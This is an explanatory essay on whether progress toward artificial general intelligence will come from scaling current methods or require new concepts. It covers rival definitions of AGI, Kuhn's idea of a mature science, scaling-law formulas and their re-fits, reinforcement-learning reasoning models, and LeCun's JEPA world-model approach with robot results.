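# Incremental and breakthrough progress in AGI research, and whether the field is maturing

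## What counts as a breakthrough, and what counts as a mature field

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across nearly the whole range of cognitive tasks. Some researchers who want to build one expect incremental progress to be enough, with laboratories enlarging and refining their existing methods until the result is general. Others think these methods lack something and that AGI will require a breakthrough. There is a separate dispute about whether the field is maturing, and some of its members were describing it as a maturing science as early as 2011. People on all sides use "AGI", "breakthrough" and "mature" in several senses, so two people can contradict each other in print even when they agree on all the facts.

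### The term and the two groups behind it

Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival the human brain and can stand in for human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, who did not know of that paper, proposed it again in 2001 as the title of a book that Ben Goertzel was putting together, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recount. (Legg is one of those colleagues, at Google DeepMind.)

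The term AGI caught on because some researchers disliked where AI had gone. According to Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026), the mainstream of the field turned from thinking machines to special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s. Then in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new term as an attempt to get back to the original goal. In the same article, Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, calls it a pejorative, a way of telling everyone else that their work was frivolous. She also points out that narrow aims such as game-playing later helped to advance machine intelligence. Researchers' stated aims may therefore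 be a poor guide to where progress comes from.

Two groups now pursue AGI, and they overlap less than one might expect. The AGI conference community grew out of a 2006 workshop of around 40 people, has held conferences since 2008 and launched a journal in 2009. Its designs range widely, from ACT-R, a program architecture that psychologists test against human behaviour, to AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that no computer could run. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) sorted the community's systems into symbolic, emergentist, hybrid and universalist kinds. The second group is the frontier laboratories, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models. They came to the goal later, with far more money, and nearly all their systems descend from one design.

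### Rival definitions

OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Scientific American, counts a system as AGI if it works largely on its own and does better than people at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires a system to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that most major intelligence tests follow. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Burnell and colleagues use a different set of ten faculties. They propose to show where a system falls within the range of scores of a representative sample of adults on each, without requiring a total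 score.

Wang defends an older reading of AGI, on which a system need not be able to solve every problem but has the potential to solve any problem, given the right experience. Wang therefore judges a system by how it learns. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects generality as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in the first place, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

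The choice of definition can decide the verdict. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). A week later, the conference community's own AGI Society responded in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), noting that neither Brockman nor Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, who had made a similar claim, named a definition, a test or a threshold.

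Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. But the test's organisers had said that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, as Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans*. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a stricter standard, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, requires parity on every ability, so the systems of 2025 failed it however well they did on most of them. The broad sense of AGI is adequate for discussing how to reach it, but anyone who claims it has arrived needs a narrower one.

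### From symbolic AI to agents

- 1956 to the 1990s. At a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, researchers debated what to call their subject, and "artificial intelligence" won. For decades most of them practised symbolic AI: they wrote programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. The Cyc project, whose team expected to write down at least a million facts and rules of common sense, carried that approach about as far as anyone has.
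- 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers and not on hand-written rules. Neural networks were an old idea that most of the field had given up on. After 2012 the field came back to them.
- 2017. Researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural-network design that processes the words of a passage in parallel and computes, for each word, how much the others bear on it.
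- 2018 to 2023. Laboratories trained ever larger transformers on text. These large language models (LLMs) reached the public with OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022.
- 2024. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model: a language model trained to work through long intermediate steps before it answers.
- 2026. Agents, which take a goal and pursue it through many steps with software tools, became ordinary working equipment. At the start of the year people were not yet commonly using models to build entire applications, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman recalled in Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the company's own figures: its agents completed 23% of such tasks without human intervention in March and 46% in October. Work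 that looked finished could still contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

### How a language model learns

A neural network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and a large language model has billions or more. Training finds good values for them in two main stages.

In pretraining, the network processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which is a word or piece of a word). The training program then computes an error from *p*, the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. The error is usually −ln *p*, so it is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. The program adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process with more text until the network has gone through trillions of words. The network learns a good deal of grammar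 and geography without explicit instruction, because both help it predict the next word.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Laboratories therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions with good responses and then by reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning from reward. In RL, the model produces several answers to a problem, a scorer rates them, and the training program changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The scorer may be a person or a second model that imitates people's preferences. For mathematics and programming, it can be an automatic check that the answer is correct or the code passes its tests. Reasoning models come from training with such checks. The reward depends on the final answer, and the model can write at any length before giving it, so training reinforces the intermediate steps that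 tend to lead to correct answers.

Researchers can improve such a model by scaling, which means using more parameters, more data and more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). They can also improve algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching the same performance with less compute. People discussing what the recipe may leave out often mention world models and continual learning. A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to one's own actions. How far language models acquire one is disputed. Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge after training without losing old knowledge. Laboratories normally freeze a model's parameters before releasing it. The model can still use what a user tells it during a conversation, or consult notes that other software keeps, but neither changes the network.

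### Three senses of "breakthrough"

A breakthrough can be a jump in measured performance well above the earlier trend. It can also be a conceptually new approach, or an idea without which nobody can reach the goal.

Suppose the best score on a test rises by five points a year for ten years. In nine of those years the gain comes from larger networks, and in the sixth year it comes from a new kind of network. A chart of the scores is a straight line, so nobody could tell from it that the sixth year's gain came from a new concept. The chart also cannot show whether that concept was indispensable, which depends on whether larger networks of the old kind would have kept adding five points a year or stalled.

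A company can produce a jump without a new concept by using ten times the usual compute at once. A rising trend also doesn't prove that researchers have every idea they need. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total score on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues rose by 30 points while long-term memory storage stayed at zero. The scale counts ten abilities at 10% each, so a system without memory storage could still reach 90%, though no higher. A rising total is therefore weak evidence that no new ideas are needed. The two scores don't show whether memory storage needs a new idea or just more engineering, and laboratories have released several models since GPT-5.

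The dispute over the route to AGI is about indispensable ideas. Much of the evidence people cite is about jumps in progress or new concepts, so it is relevant only with a further argument.

### Kuhn's picture of a mature science

Most of the vocabulary for the other dispute comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn (1962) writes in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that in the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. One school took attraction to be fundamental and treated repulsion as a mechanical side effect. Another thought electricity was a fluid, and some of its members tried to bottle it, which led them to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar won over the next generation, and electricians stopped arguing about foundations and started building better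 instruments.

Kuhn calls an achievement like Franklin's a paradigm, a concrete piece of science impressive enough to draw people away from rival schools and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Normal science is the cumulative solving of those problems within the accepted framework. Before a field has a shared paradigm, it is divided into competing schools. Its members may be good scientists, but each has to rebuild the subject from the ground up, and they spend a lot of their effort disputing fundamentals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains.

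Normal science also turns up anomalies, results that the paradigm gave no reason to expect. Scientists mostly set these aside or explain them away, and they are usually right to do so. If troublesome anomalies accumulate until scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, the field is in crisis, and a revolution may follow, replacing the old paradigm with a new one. Some of what scientists thought they had explained then becomes unexplained again, so the new paradigm does not simply add to the old one.

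In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn revised this in ways that matter for AGI. He conceded that the early schools also have paradigms of a sort, but a mature field has the kind that identifies challenging puzzles and supplies clues to their solution. He added that a revolution can occur within a community of perhaps fewer than twenty-five people and go unnoticed outside it. He also insisted that a paradigm belongs to a group of practitioners, not to a subject. So the maturity of AGI research is a separate question for the conference community, which by Wang's account has yet to converge on an objective or a technology, and for the frontier laboratories, which share a design and a training recipe.

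### Signs of maturity

Kuhn was writing about natural science, and AGI research is partly an attempt to build something, so his criteria need some adapting. Journals and specialist societies, for instance, usually arrived with a science's first paradigm, but he exempts technology from that rule, and he remarks that such trappings had lately acquired a prestige of their own. The AGI community's conferences and journal therefore prove little either way. Four other signs are more useful:

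- Agreed problems and measures. Goertzel found in 2014 that measures of partial progress towards AGI were still controversial, and in 2026 Burnell and colleagues still saw no clear framework for measuring it.
- Results that build on one another, so that a newcomer can start from the last result without first choosing a school.
- Theory that predicts, preferably in numbers and before the experiment. The obvious candidates are scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or compute.
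- Working links to other sciences, where a finding in one field changes what people do in another. This sign owes less to Kuhn, who thought communication between specialties arduous, than to AGI researchers' own claims about theory, engineering and neuroscience.

A field could show all four and still need another large idea to reach its goal. Kuhn argued that mature sciences usually develop through revolutions that replace one paradigm with another. Chemists in the 1770s were studying gases by well-established procedures when Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier isolated oxygen, and it took a new theory of combustion to explain what they had found. A field can also make steady progress without much mature science behind it. Engineers improved steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a general theory of them in 1824.

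Maturity may still make a breakthrough either more or less likely. A shared paradigm makes researchers intolerant of strange ideas, but it also makes their expectations precise enough for them to notice when something is wrong. It is hard to tell an anomaly from a problem that nobody has got round to solving. Franklin's theory of electricity never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, yet it served as a paradigm anyway. A score of zero for long-term memory could be a similarly harmless gap. It starts to look like an anomaly if the ablest people in the field keep failing to fix it with the accepted methods.

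## The case that steady improvement is enough

Supporters of this view think the laboratories already have the main ingredients of AGI. General learning methods given more compute have repeatedly beaten methods with more human knowledge built in. Supporters expect the remaining gaps to close with still more compute and many refinements, none of which needs to be a breakthrough. They argue from the history of AI, from what it takes to predict text well, and from scaling laws.

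### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the usual source for the historical argument. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, starts from the fact that the price of an arithmetic operation has fallen exponentially for decades. But a research project lasts only a few years, so researchers plan as if the compute available to them were fixed. With fixed compute, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem.

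According to Sutton, building knowledge into a program by hand always helps in the short run, and researchers find it satisfying, but in the long run it plateaus. Hand-built knowledge complicates the program, makes extra compute harder to use, and takes researchers' time away from methods that could use the compute. Eventually somebody overtakes them with a simpler program that relies on search (trying out many possibilities) or on learning.

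Sutton gives four cases. Chess programmers had spent years encoding the game's special structure, but the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, except that the winning programs also learned which positions tend to win by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical models that did far more computation beat programs with built-in knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced their hand-designed edge and shape detectors with neural networks that learn their own.

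In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman tells a similar story about his student days. When he asked his Harvard professors about doing AI research, they showed him language programs full of hard-coded grammatical analysis. He decided these would never scale to AGI.

Sutton chose the four cases himself, so they are suggestive at best, and all four are tasks where it is fairly easy to tell a right answer from a wrong one. His conclusion that general methods beat specialised ones also doesn't show that steady improvement is enough, because the right general method may not have been found yet. The vision networks he praises still have convolution built in (they apply the same small filter all over an image), and somebody had to invent that. One can accept the whole essay and still believe that AGI needs an undiscovered way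 of learning. Sutton later became a critic of language models.

### The scaling hypothesis

The case also depends on the claim that the current method will keep producing improvements until it reaches AGI. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued for this claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), just after OpenAI announced GPT-3. That model had much the same design as GPT-2 but was 117 times larger. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

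Branwen distinguishes a strong and a weak hypothesis. Under the strong hypothesis, once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Under the weak hypothesis, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind at the time, researchers still have to find the right algorithms one by one, roughly as if rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module, but each algorithm will scale once they find it.

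Branwen explains why a program that predicts text should become intelligent by following its error, measured in bits per character, as training proceeds. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. A model that has learned that *e* is more common than *z* gets about 5, and one that has learned which words exist gets 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. After that, the remaining errors are rare and hard to remove. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun in a sentence where Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things, but always getting such pronouns right, instead of guessing, lowers the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. People manage roughly 0.7 bits. To close the last part of the gap, a model has to get right which characters in a story are still alive and what happens to ice cream in a freezer, and Branwen thinks that requires real understanding.

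A model can't learn to predict large amounts of text well by memorising alone. A small table of sums takes less room in a network than a general procedure for addition, so the model relies on the table early in training. With enough text, the table would have to become enormous, and the procedure would take less room.

Branwen admits that this had long felt like a magic trick. Reaching a low enough error might require intelligence, but nothing guaranteed that training would get there. Training might have needed more text than exists, or the networks might have kept absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because its error fell about as much as the trend from smaller models implied. Even so, Branwen knew of nobody who had quantitatively predicted that the new abilities would appear at that size, or who could say what the next model would learn.

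Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI then and now runs Anthropic, had written an internal document along these lines in 2017, called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He describes it in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026). It held that clever techniques matter very little and that about seven things matter a lot. They are:

- the amount of compute
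- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or earning reward for reaching a goal
- two items to do with keeping the numbers inside the network stable during training.

Amodei still holds the hypothesis. He gives a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main remaining doubt is about work that nobody can check automatically, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he reports that training on checkable tasks already carries over to other tasks.

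Brockman is at least as confident. In April 2026 he told Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate about how far text models can go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". R&D World quotes him as saying he is "70 to 80% there". Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research head, takes a slightly different position in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025). He thinks AGI needed three large ideas (transformers, scaled-up pretraining and reasoning), that all three now exist, and that no others are needed.

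These people see unreleased models and internal measurements that outsiders don't. They also run, or used to run, companies that use the claim to raise money, so it helps to look at evidence anyone can check.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are the part of the case with numbers in it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, which is the average of the error −ln *p* over text that it had not seen. When neither data nor compute was the bottleneck, loss fell as a power of the number of parameters *N*:

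L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. When compute was allocated optimally, its exponent was 0.050, so halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is good evidence that size matters more than fine details of design, at least among transformers.

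Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Laboratories followed that advice and built models of 175, 280 and 530 billion parameters, each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the advice was wrong. During a training run, the adjustments to the model shrink on a schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run and treated the middle of a long run as if it were the end of a short one. The adjustments were still large at that point, so training on less data looked worse than it was, which distorted the estimate of the best balance between parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with schedules matched to the length of each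 run, and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion.

They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The training used about as much compute as that of Gopher, an earlier model four times its size. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on a broad test of academic knowledge, over seven points higher than Gopher.

They also fitted a formula for the loss in terms of the parameters *N* and the training tokens *D*:

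L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody could always guess the next word of a text. The second and third terms add the loss caused by a finite network and by finite training data, respectively. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For Chinchilla, the network term is 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.083, and the data term is 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding 1.69 gives a loss of 1.94. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so making both the model and the data ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute. The two terms then shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to 1.81.

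The part of the loss above the floor has halved, from about 0.25 to 0.12. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the right token has risen from about 14% to 16%, and an ideal predictor would reach only 18%.

The constants need some caution because the formula fits the original data badly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using 240 data points they recovered from the colours in a published chart. One cause was rounding. Writing β as 0.28 instead of the fitted 0.2849 adds about 13% to the data term at 100 billion tokens. The other cause was that the fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The re-fitted formula is 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366. The table compares the two versions, using unrounded constants for the re-fit.

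| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| A hundred times both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Ideal predictor | – | – | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The re-fit supports the original practical advice. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds the guidance sound. The estimated loss floor is less reliable, since the re-fit moved it by 0.13, as much as the whole gain from a hundredfold increase in compute under the original constants. The formula is therefore much better for deciding how to divide a compute budget than for estimating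 how much improvement is left.

The formula predicts loss on text like the training text, but it doesn't predict abilities, such as whether a model with a loss of 1.81 can prove a theorem that a model with a loss of 1.94 could not. Chinchilla's higher test score suggests that lower loss tends to come with better performance, but predicting when AGI will arrive also requires knowing how loss relates to ability, which these papers don't establish.

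### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Until about 2024, scaling mostly meant pretraining bigger models on more text. Since then, laboratories have put much more compute into the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, and into running the models once they are trained. A model can write for longer or make several attempts and pick among them, so users can pay for better answers from the same model.

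McGrew expected reasoning to define 2025 while pretraining ran into diminishing returns. But laboratories kept working on pretraining. Amodei said in February 2026 that it was still yielding gains, and Brockman told Kantrowitz about Spud, a newly pretrained base model that drew on perhaps two years of research. In remarks that R&D World quotes, Brockman said that a better pretrained model makes fewer mistakes when it practises, so reinforcement learning goes faster.

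Amodei told Patel that other companies had published mathematics contest results in which scores rose linearly with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern across a wide variety of tasks. This means that each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. For example, if a score rose by five points with every tenfold increase in compute, going from 60 to 80 would take 10,000 times the compute.

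A laboratory that has spent little on reinforcement learning can quickly afford to increase that spending tenfold a few times. Once the spending rivals the cost of pretraining, another tenfold increase is as hard to pay for as it would be in pretraining. Each attempt also provides less information to learn from. In pretraining, the program computes an error for every token, whereas a check on the final answer gives only one score for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens.

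Patel objected that there is no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning, and Amodei did not produce one. Amodei's evidence is his own description of his company's private curves. It may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot test it as Besiroglu and colleagues tested Chinchilla's formula.

Brockman offers an anecdote about the effect of compute at the time of use. A physicist who had been working on a problem for some time gave it to an OpenAI model and had a solution twelve hours later. That is impressive if the solution holds up, but it doesn't show how the result would have changed with six hours or a hundred.

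People disagree about whether this shift continued earlier work or introduced a new idea, but there is a good case for continuity. Amodei's 2017 hypothesis allowed for either objective, predicting text or earning reward. Sutton had named search and learning as the two methods that scale, and the chess machine of 1997 did its heavy computing during the game, much as a reasoning model does while it answers. Reasoning models also still use transformers.

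On the other reading, reasoning was a discovery. McGrew counts it as a separate foundational advance, alongside transformers and pretraining. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe how well a model predicts text, and nobody could have derived from them that training on checkable problems would teach a model to work through long arguments. Someone had to discover that, and pretraining was expected to yield smaller and smaller gains in the meantime.

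Each side is partly right about the history, because old techniques were combined in a new way. It is harder to say whether the combination was necessary, because laboratories changed course before anyone learned how far pretraining alone would go. Better pretraining also makes the later stages work better, so their contributions are now hard to separate.

### Data, power, money and diminishing returns

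Data is the most obvious limit. In one projection by Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens, over 200 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. Repeating the same text is not a simple solution, because the researchers claim their results hold only when a model goes through its data no more than once.

Supporters reply that reinforcement learning needs less text, since the model produces its own attempts and the laboratory supplies problems and a way to check the answers. But someone has to build these practice environments, and companies now sell ones that teach models to use particular office software. Patel asked why anyone would need them if the models were close to learning on the job as people do. Amodei answered by comparing reinforcement learning with pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and generalised poorly,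 while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same pattern as the range of practice tasks widens.

He does concede that it is puzzling that models train on trillions of words when people need far fewer. He suggests that pretraining falls somewhere between human learning and human evolution, because a network starts out with random numbers and a baby starts out with a brain that evolution has already shaped. He guesses that the difference in data may not matter. But it will matter a great deal if data on some important kind of work is scarce.

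Power and money both limit how much a laboratory can increase its compute. On the same chips, a hundred times the compute takes about a hundred times the electricity, so a laboratory has to find that power or wait for more efficient chips. Sutton assumed that compute would keep getting cheaper, but a laboratory that increases its compute faster than the price falls has to spend more.

Branwen thought in 2020 that money was not yet an obstacle, because GPT-3 had been cheap by the standards of government science. The largest data-centre companies now have capital spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that Amodei said Anthropic spends more cautiously because even a slight miscalculation could sink the company.

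His answer to the money problem is revenue. Anthropic's grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He expected growth to slow somewhat in 2026 and pointed out that revenue can't outgrow the economy. So scaling may continue as long as each generation of models brings in enough revenue to pay for the next, which depends on customers as well as science.

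Scarce compute also limits how many approaches a laboratory can pursue. OpenAI dropped its video-generation product because it could not support two lines of models built in very different ways. When Kantrowitz asked whether the company might miss something by concentrating on text models, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes". If text models do lack something, laboratories that concentrated on them will have done less work on the alternatives.

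Critics also object that returns diminish, which supporters accept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, under the 2020 scaling law, each doubling of model or data size lowers the loss by only a few percent, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curve had to flatten eventually. Supporters usually reply with Branwen's point about Janelle's ice cream, that equal reductions in loss need not be equally valuable, and that the last small ones may account for most of what people call reasoning. This is plausible, but it depends on what the remaining errors consist of, which the scaling laws don't measure.

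According to R&D World, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that scaling laws are observations like Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser computer chips, and that Moore's law stopped holding. He is right that scaling laws are observations. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats it as an open question why loss follows a power law at all, so no theory guarantees that the trend will continue.

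Marcus also thinks the trend has begun to fade, and cites the disappointing reception of GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4. This argument is weaker, because he made it in October 2025 and laboratories have released much stronger models since. A model can also disappoint its users while its loss falls exactly as the formula predicts. The newer models don't prove that the trend is continuing, though, because they differ from GPT-5 in method as well as scale.

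### Whether "scaling" still means anything

Critics also complain that if every new method counts as scaling once it works, no result could count against the scaling hypothesis. In 2020, scaling meant larger models and more text. It later came to include reinforcement learning, and then longer reasoning when a model is in use. Brockman now adds the harness, the software that supplies a model with context and lets it take actions.

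*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, reasonably concludes that Amodei's basic view of scaling hasn't changed since 2017 and that he isn't rewriting history. But the view may have stayed the same because it was vague to begin with. Two items on his list, "the quality and breadth of the data" and "an objective that can keep scaling", are broad enough to cover many future inventions. The last few years are consistent with the list, but this is only modest evidence for it.

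The hypothesis would be in doubt if laboratories could make further progress only by building in a special module for logic or for physical objects, or if models failed to gain some ability even as compute, data and training tasks all kept growing.

Long-term memory is a good test of whether steady improvement is enough, since both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for it on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Amodei says that models already learn well from material within a context of a million tokens, and that the only obstacle to longer contexts is the cost of running the models. He will be right about memory if longer contexts and broader training let a model learn a job over several months as a new employee would, but not if researchers first have to invent a new way for a network to keep learning after release, even if that method then needs enormous amounts of compute.

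## The case that new concepts are needed

Most people who think AGI needs a new concept agree that scaling works, but they doubt that it will ever produce certain human abilities. The news site Transformer surveyed them in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* and found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, Ilya Sutskever, François Chollet and Gary Marcus have made the best-known versions of the argument, and each thinks something different is missing.

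### LeCun: a model of the world

LeCun, who developed the convolutional network and was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, left the company in late 2025 to pursue an alternative to language models. He objects to training models to predict words. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) explains that language is a compressed summary people produce for one another, so a network that predicts the next word mostly learns how people communicate. A network that predicts video has to account for objects that move and that still exist when hidden from view.

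At a conference in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He has often estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry perhaps 2 million bytes a second. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model.

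Children get a lot of data, but this count of bytes doesn't show that they need it all. Most of what reaches the eye in one second is nearly identical to what reached it a second earlier, and children who are born blind also learn to talk and reason well.

The obvious way to learn from video is to predict the missing or upcoming pixels. In a film of a field, that means predicting where each blade of grass will be, which is hopeless. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), from 2022, predicts something more abstract:

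1. The training program hides parts of a video clip.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible parts into an encoding, which is a long list of numbers.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives this encoding and the positions of the hidden parts, and predicts the encoding of what is hidden.
4. A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip. The program compares its encoding of the hidden parts with the prediction, and adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the difference.

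If *x* is the clip with parts hidden, *m* marks their positions and *y* is the whole clip, the error is

‖P(E(x), m) − E′(y)‖₁

E is the encoder, P is the predictor and E′ is the copy. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers, counting only the hidden parts.

Because the program compares encodings rather than pixels, the encoder can reduce the error by leaving out the grass. Leaving out a thrown ball doesn't offer the same reduction, since the ball's path is predictable. But if the encoder gave every clip the same encoding, the prediction would always be perfect and the network would have learned nothing. Designers prevent this by making the copy lag behind the encoder and by not adjusting the copy directly to reduce the error. LeJEPA, a 2025 version, instead requires the encodings to be spread out in a bell-shaped cloud, so they can't all be the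 same.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tried the idea on robots. They trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. Then they froze it and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with records of its movements. The predictor estimates how the encoding of the scene will change if the arm makes a given movement.

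To carry out a task, the system encodes a photograph of the goal. It samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each, and samples again around the ones that come closest to the goal. After ten rounds the arm makes the best movement, the camera takes another picture, and the process repeats.

The researchers used arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. For comparison, they further trained Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations, on data from the same kind of arm. Each figure in the table averages ten trials in each laboratory.

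| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The V-JEPA 2 paper also compares its model with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many possible movements in each round, making it about 150 times faster per movement evaluated. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that predicting every pixel is wasteful, at least for robot planning.

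It is weaker evidence about intelligence. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, so they had done the longer-range planning themselves. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. Both networks are transformers whose performance improved with more data, parameters and training, so LeCun's alternative still uses scaling.

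Later work has clarified when JEPA works. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that under certain conditions LeJEPA recovers the real variables behind what it observes, such as the angles of a robot's joints. One condition is that these variables follow a bell curve, and the guarantee fails for every other distribution.

*Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a test of this on a simulated arm with two joints. The encodings accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles when the training data covered the possible positions evenly, but never more than half when the data came from an arm pursuing a goal.

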